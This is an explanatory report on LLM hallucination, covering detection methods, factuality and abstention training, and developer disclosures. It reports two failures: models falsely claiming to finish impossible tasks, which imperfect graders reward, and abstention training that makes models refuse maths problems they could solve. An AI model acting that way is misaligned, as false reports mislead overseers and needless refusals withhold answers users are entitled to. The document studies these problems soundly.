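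The grouping step can separate answers that agree. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in others, the software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

### Falsehoods that a model repeats

If a model has picked up the myth that people use only 10% of their brains and repeats it in all ten of its answers, the answers fall into one group. Their semantic entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers, because the formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true. A majority vote would also return the myth, SelfCheckGPT would detect no inconsistency, and the model would probably repeat the myth when asked a checking question.

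Farquhar and colleagues say they designed semantic entropy only for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, which they call confabulations. (Kim and colleagues use that word for errors that no rewording fixes.) *TruthfulQA* consists of popular misconceptions, so it is a hard test for such a method. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on it. Wrong answers varied slightly more than right ones, but not by enough to tell them apart.

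Models also repeat errors that aren't myths. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that a model can give a false answer with high certainty even when it has learned the right one. *HACK* (2025) therefore sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge and by how certain it is, and agreement between samples is evidence only of the certainty.

This limit may matter more as models improve. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), the number of errors that a model repeats across samples stays the same or grows with model size. If larger models make fewer errors overall, repeated errors will make up a larger share of their errors, and methods based on agreement will catch a smaller share.

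A supplied text can also make a model consistently wrong. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) built a filter that decided whether to withhold an answer by averaging three signals: how much three samples disagreed, whether rewording the question changed the answer, and how little the answer overlapped with the supplied text. With this filter, GPT-4o still gave unwarranted answers to seven of ten questions with contradictory sources. It consistently followed one source, so its answers looked stable and well supported.

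A one-line instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient reduced those seven to zero, but it also made GPT-4o refuse one of ten questions that it could have answered. Ten questions of each kind are far too few for a reliable rate, but the comparison is a reason to expect more elaborate checks to outperform a simple instruction before they are adopted.

Checking an answer against an outside source can work better than checking it against the model's other answers. Manakul and colleagues scored GPT-3's passages both ways, and the scores correlated more closely with human judgements when they used the opening of the real Wikipedia article (0.86) than when they used GPT-3's other attempts (0.78). Using Wikipedia, however, means looking things up again.

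### Reading the model's internal state

While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model's statement is false. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on statements already marked true or false. Probing doesn't change the language model and requires only one answer from it.

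*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which avoids repeated sampling but still misses errors that the model repeats across samples. A probe trained directly on true and false statements can in principle catch those errors too.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that flag false names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label such details in long answers from several open models. They then compared the probes with other signals. The figures are AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model from December 2024:

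| | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Maths problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and it can be computed from a single answer. Semantic entropy did about as well on trivia in this study as in the original one, but it beat token entropy only on maths. The scoring may be part of the reason, because it used only the words that contained the answer, which left little room for the differences in phrasing that semantic entropy is meant to ignore.

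Small models can behave differently. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a half-billion-parameter model that answered a multiple-choice question with D. Its token entropy was practically zero, meaning that it assigned nearly all the probability to each token it wrote, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C.

The results probably overstate the probes' lead slightly. The same labelling process produced the training and test data, so a probe can score higher by learning the patterns in that process's labels, including its mistakes. A person who audited 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

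### How well do detectors hold up?

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), the largest comparison of detection methods, found that many published results overstated how well the methods work. It tested 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few of them on 11 other open models. In four of the six test collections, the text that the model read contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compared wording scored 0.98 without any access to the model. One of the researchers' own probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

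On HaluBench, a collection without this flaw, a simple probe design from 2023 averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.56, barely better than guessing, and was also close to guessing on two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. It did much better in its original test, but the two tests differ in several ways. For example, the original test used biographies invented by GPT-3 that had errors in most sentences, which may have made contradictions between versions easy to find. These results don't show how well semantic entropy itself works, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested only probes that predict it.

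Part of the probe's score of 0.88 may also come from the way false answers are phrased, since the wording-only program scored 0.77 on HaluBench.

Results on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people checked against supplied documents, conflict even more. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their table lists one at 0.78. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports 0.89 for a probe attached to a separate model that reads the finished answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their probes on only about 400 RAGTruth answers, which may explain some of the gap.

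A probe also has to work on questions unlike those it was trained on. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that existing detectors did no better than chance on unfamiliar data, and recommended detecting narrower types of error in specific stretches of text. The probe by Obeso and colleagues does this, and its score did not drop on medical questions that weren't in its training data. Narrow probes therefore look more promising than general ones, but they miss some errors. For example, a probe that detects false names would miss a sentence that credits a real person with a real prize they never won.

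### From a flag to a better answer

The best probe by Obeso and colleagues, which slightly alters the model, caught about 70% of false details in long answers while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. A probe with these rates becomes less useful as the model makes fewer errors, so a detector has to improve along with the model to stay as useful. If 200 of 1,000 details are false, the probe flags 140 false details and 80 true ones, so most flags are right. If a better model gets only 20 of 1,000 wrong, the probe flags 14 false details and 98 true ones, so seven out of eight flags are wrong.

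The researchers also used a probe to prevent hallucinations. On SimpleQA, they stopped Llama-3.3-70B as soon as the probe's score passed a threshold and replaced the answer with "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold raised the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers concluded that the method wasn't reliable enough for real products.

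A system can replace a flagged answer instead of withholding it. In the multiple-choice example above, the system passed the question to a model six times larger, which answered it correctly. A flag could also trigger a web search. Either way, the system uses the extra time and computation only on flagged answers.

The checks themselves differ enormously in cost. Some of these figures follow from the descriptions of the methods:

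| Method | Extra work for one answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 39 more answers in the main experiments; 4 to 9 give most of the gain | The most common answer |
| Chain-of-Verification, most thorough version | 22 more prompts for ten checking questions | A revised answer |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 more passages, and about 160 comparisons for a passage of eight sentences | A score for each sentence |
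| Semantic entropy | Ten more answers, and 18 to 90 comparisons to group them | A score for the question |
| Simple probe | Almost none, once someone has labelled the training data | A score for each token |

Software can run many of these steps at the same time, so a check that takes 20 times the computation needn't take 20 times as long. Fewer samples can also be enough, as SelfCheckGPT did nearly as well with four passages as with 20. Still, a company that answers billions of questions would notice even a doubling of its computing costs. Developers can instead use agreement between samples as a reward in training, so that most of the extra computation happens once, during training, rather than with every answer.

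### Did these methods reach the chatbots?

Developers have openly reported test scores obtained by voting. In its 2023 technical report on Gemini Ultra, Google gave a headline score of 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Google took 32 samples per question and used the majority answer when enough of them agreed. With a single answer, the model scored 84.0%. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 scored 74% on a maths competition with one attempt per problem and 83% with a vote among 64 attempts.

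These scores show that the companies knew the method and found that it worked, but not that a chatbot uses it when someone asks about a drug or a court case. The scores also come from exams and maths, where a wrong answer isn't usually what people mean by a hallucination. And self-consistency is older than ChatGPT, so the basic idea didn't come from later research.

Jason Wei connects that paper to later work on hallucination. He co-wrote it at Google and then led OpenAI's SimpleQA paper, which measured a model's confidence by how often it gave the same answer when asked a question 100 times. SimpleQA uses this repetition only for measurement and doesn't change the model's answers.

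It is less clear whether companies use Chain-of-Verification, SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy, because they disclose little about what their software does between receiving a question and showing an answer. Recommendations to use these methods are easier to find than records of their use. For example, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical software but doesn't document a hospital that uses it.

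The two-answer experiment by Kalai and colleagues cut wrong answers for all four leading models. The extra comparison should have made little difference if the companies had already been withholding answers that changed between attempts. This is indirect evidence that whatever checking those models did still let many such answers through.

Reasoning models often write a tentative answer, question it and change it, a process that closely resembles Chain-of-Verification. When OpenAI announced o1, it said the model learns to recognise and correct its mistakes. DeepSeek reported in its 2025 paper on R1 that an early version began to re-examine its own steps during reinforcement learning, although nobody had programmed it to. Both companies attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, so the resemblance alone is not evidence that either borrowed from the research on checking.

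Models may also have developed an internal equivalent of a probe. Obeso and colleagues cite two interpretability studies from 2025 that found patterns in a model's activations that track whether it recognises a person or thing. These patterns influence whether the model answers or abstains, and they too arose in training, not from an added detector.

A chain of thought is also only partly like Chain-of-Verification, because the draft stays in view while the model checks it. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested a version of their method that kept the draft, questions and answers in one prompt, and it did worse on biographies than their other versions. Its share of supported claims was 61%, compared with 64% when the model answered each question in a separate prompt and 71% when it also compared each answer with the draft. They attribute the difference to models repeating falsehoods already in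 their context. The same weakness may help explain why some reasoning models hallucinated more in 2025 even though they appeared to check their answers.

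## Can training teach a model to be factual or to admit ignorance?

Training can teach a model to be more factual and to admit ignorance, at least if the model is small. In the best experiments, it cut false claims in biographies or wrong answers to short questions by more than half. It also adds almost no computation once the model is in use, whereas sampling and checking require extra computation for every answer. But post-training can also make a model less reliable on facts, and a model that learns to admit ignorance may do so on questions it could have answered. Developers confirm in their reports that they train against hallucination, though some say little about how.

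### When correct examples do harm

Post-training usually starts with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. An example might pair the question "Where is Benedict?" with the correct answer, Hubbard County. If the model learned this in pretraining, the example only shows it how to present the fact. Otherwise, the example trains the model to give a specific answer without any basis, and it may learn to do the same with other questions. Leo Gao raised this concern in 2021, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised it in 2023.

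Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model about each fact 170 times, with varied prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, trained a copy of the model on each set and tested each copy on other facts. The model always answered, so any fall in accuracy meant an equal rise in wrong answers.

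A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. For a set that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both halves. In the experiment, accuracy with such a set also fell by about four points, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

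The model lost facts it had previously known. When the training set contained only facts new to the model, its accuracy on questions about its best-known facts fell from 96% early in training to 56% by the time it had memorised the whole set.

Training on unknown facts did most of its harm late, as training continued to 50 passes through the training set, because the model learned these facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, and at that point removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping early, so the experiment is better evidence of a risk in post-training than of why commercial chatbots hallucinate. It also tested only one model, on short answers.

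### A habit of guessing, or damage to nearby facts?

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the harm on newer models but doubt that a learned habit of guessing explains it. Their smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, at first correctly answered 93% of questions about a set of well-known facts, but only about 78% after it had also learned 8,000 new facts.

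To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries some invented places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Learning a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while learning a million codes lowered it by at most four. They conclude that a new fact disturbs similar facts already in the model, so learning where Bergadena is can change the answer for Milan. If the model had simply learned to guess, the codes should have lowered accuracy as much as the names did.

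This is strong evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out a habit of guessing. The tests covered only facts the model had known, so they couldn't have detected more guessing about things it never knew. Gekhman and colleagues also found that learning unknown facts made a model worse at kinds of questions that were absent from training. Learning where places are, for example, could make it worse at naming who founded a company. Interference between similar names doesn't easily explain that, and interference and a habit of guessing may well both be real.

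Interference has a fairly simple remedy, called self-distillation. The researchers save a copy of the model from early in training and penalise later versions for drifting away from the copy's probabilities:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × distance from the saved copy

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, the model lost about 2 points of accuracy on old facts instead of 15, and still learned nearly as many new ones. When trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, which are closer to what developers use, it lost 1.7 points instead of 7.4. The method protects what a model has learned but doesn't teach the model to abstain.

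### Training on the more accurate draft

A developer can also reward accuracy directly. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this without human fact-checkers, who had taken about nine minutes per biography in an earlier study. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes ten short biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each one into single claims, and a smaller model checks the claims against Wikipedia.
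3. Software pairs up the biographies and marks the one with the larger share of supported claims as better.
4. Training makes the better biography in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 comparisons. The last step uses direct preference optimization, a technique from 2023 that minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × (gain of the better text − gain of the worse text))

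A text's gain is the change in the logarithm of its probability since training began, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss shrinks as the better text's gain increases relative to the worse text's.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a model answers it 20 times. The share of answers that agree becomes the claim's score. This is the idea behind semantic entropy, but here the repeated sampling happens only during training. The results for biographies by Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, were:

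| Version of Llama 2 | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Wrong, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 25% |
| Trained on example biographies | 12.2 | 5.2 | 30% |
| The same, then on pairs scored by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 10% |
| The same, then on pairs scored by agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 15% |

The headline result is an error rate 58% lower than the chat version's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. This overstates the method's benefit because it compares a model specialized in biographies with a general chatbot. Applying the same training to the chat version itself cut its error rate by about a third on biographies and an eighth on medical questions. Those figures are probably a better guide to what a company could have expected.

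Human reviewers confirmed the gains measured by the automatic checker, though. They judged 58% of the claims in an older Llama model's biographies to be correct before this training and 85% after it. The writing became less conversational.

The better biography in a pair can still contain false claims, and the training then makes those claims more likely. *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, an online survey of the field, describes Mask-DPO, a 2025 method that excludes from training the false sentences in the better text and the true sentences in the worse one. According to the survey, the method raised a factuality score from 49% to 78%.

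### Teaching a model to output "I am unsure"

A model can also learn to flag the questions it is likely to get wrong. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, had a model answer every question in a training set once and compared its answers with the correct ones. They added "I am sure" to the correct answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, then trained the model on the result.

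They tested this on questions that have no answer because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. Their largest model, with 13 billion parameters, declined to answer 96% to 98% of them, compared with 2% to 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that declined every question would have scored 100% on these tests, so the high rates don't show that the model declined only when it should.

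Gekhman and colleagues tried a similar idea on questions that do have answers. In a training set where the model didn't know half the facts, they replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". After long training, the model answered 21% of all test questions wrongly and 34% correctly, compared with 61% and 39% when it had trained on the real answers. For most uses, losing five correct answers per hundred questions to avoid forty wrong ones is worthwhile. However, the test questions closely resembled the training questions, and refusal training turned out to be much less reliable when they didn't.

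### Rewards that put abstaining between right and wrong

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn by trial and error which questions to skip. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The team, mostly from Meta, trained versions of Llama and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

For each question, the model produces a group of responses. Training then makes a response more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. If a group of four contains two abstentions and two wrong answers, the scores are 0, 0, −1 and −1. The average is −0.5, so the model learns to abstain more on such questions. If another group contains two correct answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.25, so the model learns to abstain less. The same reward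 therefore discourages abstention on questions the model can often answer.

As on a test with penalties for wrong answers, these rewards determine how confident the model should be before it answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, which is better than abstaining for 0 points but worse than abstaining for 0.5. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried four values with Llama 3.1, using a set of factual questions with documents found by search:

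| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct, share of all questions | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 16% | 34% |

The model behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. Raising the reward from −1 to 0 halved the number of wrong answers and removed fewer than four correct answers per hundred questions. Raising it again to 0.5 was a worse trade-off, because it removed about six correct answers and fewer than four wrong ones.

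The researchers recommend 0 because it gave the highest score on their main measure, correct answers minus wrong ones. This is unsurprising because the reward and the measure use the same weights. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the last row is better than the third. A developer that ranks models only by accuracy would choose the first row.

Across four sets of questions, this training cut Llama's wrong answers from 53% to 20% of all questions when it worked without search, while its correct answers fell only from 32% to 31%. With search, wrong answers fell from 54% to 19% and correct answers rose from 38% to 44%. Three of the four sets weren't used in the training, so the model hadn't just learned which questions in one collection to avoid. When the same training gave no credit for abstaining, the model with search answered more questions correctly,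 52%, but got the other 48% wrong.

KnowRL, another method from 2025, checks facts at each step of the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. Atmakuru and Goyal found that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce false statements in the reasoning that leads to it, and KnowRL targets that problem. The survey reports that KnowRL reduced incorrect outputs by 20.3 percentage points without hurting reasoning.

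In *TruthRL*, the model decides whether to answer. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) instead trains a model to answer every time and label each answer "sure" or "unsure". During training, the model generates ten answers to each question, which are grouped by meaning. The model earns a reward for labeling an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five answers, or "unsure" if the group is smaller. It earns a separate reward if the answer is correct.

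Like other methods based on agreement, this fails when a model repeats the same false claim in all ten answers, because the model then gets the confidence reward for labelling the claim "sure". The reward for correct answers favours changing the answer, but not the label.

### The price in needless refusals

A model may learn to abstain far too broadly. The table gives the share of all questions answered correctly on tests unlike the training questions. It counts an answer labelled "unsure" as an abstention. The first row comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues, and the others are results that An and Xu obtained with Llama 3:

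| Test | Before training | After R-Tuning | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 83% | 2% | 85% |
| Trivia | 68% | 26% | 62% |
| Science exams | 65% | 15% | 52% |
| Real Google queries | 37% | 11% | 22% |

After R-Tuning on factual questions, the model abstained on 91% of the maths problems. It had solved 83% of them before, so at least 74% were problems that it had solved and now refused to answer.

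Both teams were comparing R-Tuning with their own methods, and may not have tried hard to make it work well. The version in the first row also replaced answers with "I don't know", whereas the original added "I am unsure" to them. Still, the two teams used different training questions and found the same problem. Reinforcement learning greatly reduced it, and removed it on maths. On Google queries, however, the model still lost about two fifths of its correct answers with the newer method.

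The models in the table were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results can't show whether larger models are better at learning where their knowledge ends.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI was training against hallucination before any of these methods appeared. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) states that the company trained GPT-4 to hallucinate less, using data from earlier models such as ChatGPT. The company also collected real outputs flagged as untrue and used corrected versions in its tests. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's tests of hallucination, but the two models differed in many ways, so the improvement doesn't measure the effect of this training. R-Tuning and the study by Tian and colleagues came out eight months later and can't have contributed to the improvement.

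Meta's report on Llama 3 has a much clearer link to published research. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" instead of adding knowledge. Meta put this into practice as follows:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times without the passage.
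4. Use Llama 3 to judge whether each answer is correct, according to the passage, and whether it is informative.
5. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, write a refusal and use it as a training example.

Meta's method closely resembles R-Tuning, with the useful difference that Meta tested the model on text it had already trained on. Gekhman and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, say their insights went into Llama 3's training. If so, Meta got the idea from a competitor's published research.

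The dates make this less certain, because the Google paper appeared in May 2024 and Meta's report in July, which left little time to read the paper, design a method and train a model with it. Meta also cites a 2020 paper for the same principle. Meta may have chosen the approach first and cited the Google paper later as support.

The method also did not make Llama 3 cautious. Wei, Yang and colleagues started from a Llama 3.1 model covered in Meta's report. Before their own training, it answered 53% of the questions wrongly without search and abstained on only about 15%. Their training lowered the share of wrong answers to 20%, so Meta had left considerable room for improvement. The fact that a developer adopted a published idea is therefore not enough to show that the idea lowered hallucination much.

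OpenAI says reducing factual hallucinations was one of its focuses in training GPT-5. It trained the model to browse, and also aimed to reduce errors when the model relied on what it had learned. But the section on hallucinations in GPT-5's system card doesn't disclose what data or rewards OpenAI used for this. The card gives more detail about the training against flattery, in which OpenAI scored the model's responses and used the score as a reward.

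A related problem is that a model may claim to have done something it couldn't do. According to OpenAI, a confident false claim can trick an imperfect grader and earn a high reward, so reinforcement learning may encourage such claims. To counter this, the company rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't do a task. OpenAI made tasks impossible by disabling tools or deleting parts of requests, and also set coding tasks that the model couldn't finish, for example because it lacked network access or the necessary hardware.

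On coding tasks of this kind, OpenAI classed 17% of the model's responses as deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. With broken browsing tools, the share fell from 61% to 11%. The model did better than o3 with 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle in the coding tasks. OpenAI trained the model on the same kinds of situation, which probably caused much of the improvement. This training is similar in principle to the experiment by Shi and colleagues, who rewarded "I don't know" on unanswerable maths problems and published their results about three months before GPT-5's release. OpenAI doesn't credit a published method for its approach. The outside work it names in these parts of the card, such as LongFact, FActScore and AbstentionBench, supplied tests.

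Anthropic has worked on the same failure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes lower hallucination as a core training objective. When a task required a tool that Anthropic hadn't provided, the model avoided inventing results 85% of the time, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 often wrote out a fake command and its fake result. The summary doesn't describe the training method, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from rewards like OpenAI's, published research or something else.

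## Would hallucination rates have fallen without this research?

Hallucination rates would probably have fallen without the research published after 2022, but somewhat later or by less. Much of the improvement on closed-book questions came from models having more factual knowledge, and hallucination research contributed little to that. The rest came from models guessing less. The research may well have helped there, but companies also had commercial reasons to reduce guessing, and some of the ideas they needed were older than ChatGPT.

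### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can give fewer wrong answers by knowing more of the right ones or by abstaining more often when it doesn't know. On AA-Omniscience, wrong answers as a share of all questions are w = (1 − a) × h, where a is accuracy and h is the test's hallucination rate. The difference in w between two models splits exactly into two parts:

change in w = −(mean h) × (change in a) + (1 − mean a) × (change in h)

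The first part is the effect of knowledge and the second is the effect of guessing. Each mean is the average of the two models' figures.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of about 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which is the share of the questions it did not get right that it answered wrongly rather than declining to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released three months later, had an accuracy of about 55% and a hallucination rate of 50%. Wrong answers therefore fell by about 18 percentage points, from about 40% to 23% of all questions. Greater knowledge accounts for less than one point of that drop, and reduced guessing for about 17 points.

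Published accuracy figures for the two models differ slightly. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives 54% for Gemini 3 Pro, while The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives 53%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) gives 53% for its successor. A month later, Artificial Analysis listed the two models at 56% and 55%.

| Accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Change in wrong answers, points | From knowledge | From guessing |
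|---|---|---|---|
| 53% and 53% (at launch) | −17.9 | 0.0 | −17.9 |
| 56% and 55% (March 2026) | −16.2 | +0.7 | −16.9 |
| 54% and 55% (mixed dates) | −18.0 | −0.7 | −17.3 |

In every row, the hallucination rate fell almost entirely because models guessed less. The small gain in knowledge in the last row probably comes from combining figures from different dates.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, improved in the opposite way, mostly by answering more questions correctly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 38.2% for GPT-4o to 62.5%, while the hallucination rate fell from 61.8% to 37.1%. These rates appear to be shares of all questions, since each model's pair adds up to about 100%. If so, greater knowledge accounts for 24.3 points of the 24.7-point fall in hallucinations. GPT-4.5 still abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, so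 greater caution can explain very little of the improvement.

OpenAI attributes GPT-4.5's broader knowledge to more computing power and data, and to improvements in the model's design and training. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* states more generally that scaling up this kind of training lowers hallucination rates. This is OpenAI's own explanation, and the company also changed post-training, but the figures fit the explanation.

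On PersonQA, GPT-4.5 answered far more questions correctly than GPT-4o, but it was more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports 28% accuracy and a 52% hallucination rate for GPT-4o, and 78% and 19% for GPT-4.5. If these rates are also shares of all questions, greater knowledge cut wrong answers by about 40 percentage points, and more frequent guessing added back about seven. The size of the overall fall is uncertain because the news article on o3 and o4-mini gives GPT-4o's hallucination rate as only 30%.

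The same calculation for other pairs gives a mixed picture. The first two rows use SimpleQA and the others use the first version of AA-Omniscience. All figures are percentage points of all questions:

| Models | Change in wrong answers | From knowledge | From guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | −25 | −24 | −1 |
| o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini | −49 | +1 | −50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | at least −12 | at least −12 | 0 |
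| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | −16 | +1 | −17 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | −12 | −15 | +3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | about −20 | about −3 | about −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 | −11 | −4 | −7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Fable 5.1 | +5 | −11 | +16 |

The third row gives a minimum because The Decoder reports the same 88% rate for both Gemini models but no exact accuracy for the older one. The older model's accuracy can't have been above 39%, the record before Gemini 3 Pro. Google therefore cut wrong answers first by giving its models more knowledge and then by making them guess less. At OpenAI, wrong answers fell by about 29 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, with about half of the drop coming from more knowledge and half from less guessing.

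This split describes the results but not their causes, and it can exaggerate both parts. When a model learns answers to questions it used to abstain on, its hallucination rate rises even though it gives no more wrong answers. The formula then gives a reduction from knowledge and an equal increase from guessing. This effect may explain some of the extra guessing in the rows for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1.

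The split also covers only short questions that models answered without search. It can't be applied to the large improvements in GPT-5's long answers, because OpenAI didn't report how many facts the models left out.

### What larger models can explain

Larger models answer more questions correctly, but they don't reliably guess less. Jackson and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, which has nine billion parameters, scored higher on the AA-Omniscience index than some larger models.

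Size probably also explains part of Gemini 3 Pro's improvement. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) suggests that the model's large lead in accuracy may mean it is much bigger than its competitors. Google hasn't disclosed the model's size, so this is an informed guess.

Abstaining correctly may even be easier for a small model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no ability in Māori can simply output "I don't know", while one with a little ability has to estimate whether its answer is right.

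Still, greater knowledge alone could have lowered the share of wrong answers a lot. GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly. In September 2026, the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, at 67%. If its hallucination rate had also been 81%, it would have answered 0.33 × 0.81, or about 27%, of all questions wrongly. It actually answered about 24% wrongly. Nearly all of the difference in wrong answers between the two models would therefore exist even if nobody had tried to reduce guessing.

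The same calculation gives a different result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that guessed as readily as Gemini 3 Pro would need about 74% accuracy to give as few wrong answers as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with 55%. No model had reached 74% on that version of the test by September 2026. Without the reduction in guessing, Google would have had to wait for a considerably more knowledgeable model to get so few wrong answers.

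Giving a model more knowledge can also be expensive. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as very large and more expensive than GPT-4o, and wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to outside developers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, cost the same per token as its predecessor. A company has good reason to halve its hallucination rate if it can do so without raising its prices, wherever the method comes from.

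### Did the falls follow the papers?

If published research lowered hallucination rates, they should have fallen some time after the number of papers grew. That number rose steeply in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI reported large improvements for InstructGPT and GPT-4, which both came too early to benefit from those papers. Companies could therefore make progress without them.

The timing of the later falls makes an effect of research more plausible, since methods could reasonably take two or three years to pass from a paper into a product. In 2024, GPT-4o abstained on only about 1% of SimpleQA's questions. Large reductions in guessing came with gpt-5-thinking-mini in August 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and Grok 4.20 in March 2026. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 guessed wrong in 22% of the cases where it didn't have the answer,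 a record low at the time.

But guessing increased with o3 and o4-mini in 2025, and again with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, while the literature kept growing. Anyone who credits the research with a delayed success each time the rate fell also has to explain the increases in between.

The delay between a paper and its use is also too uncertain for a strict test. Meta's report on Llama 3 cited a Google paper that was two months old, while nearly three years separated the 2020 paper on retrieval-augmented generation from Microsoft's chatbot in Bing. If any delay from two months to three years is allowed, almost every fall in hallucination rates since 2023 fits the timing of some research. Developers' computing power and user numbers grew over the same period, so those explanations fit the timing too.

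The timing fits AA-Omniscience, launched in November 2025, more closely. Within four months, Google and xAI both released models with much lower hallucination rates on it. Its public ranking had shown both companies doing badly, which could have prompted them to act. But they may have started working on the problem before the ranking existed, and the rates of OpenAI's next major models rose.

### The same papers, different rates

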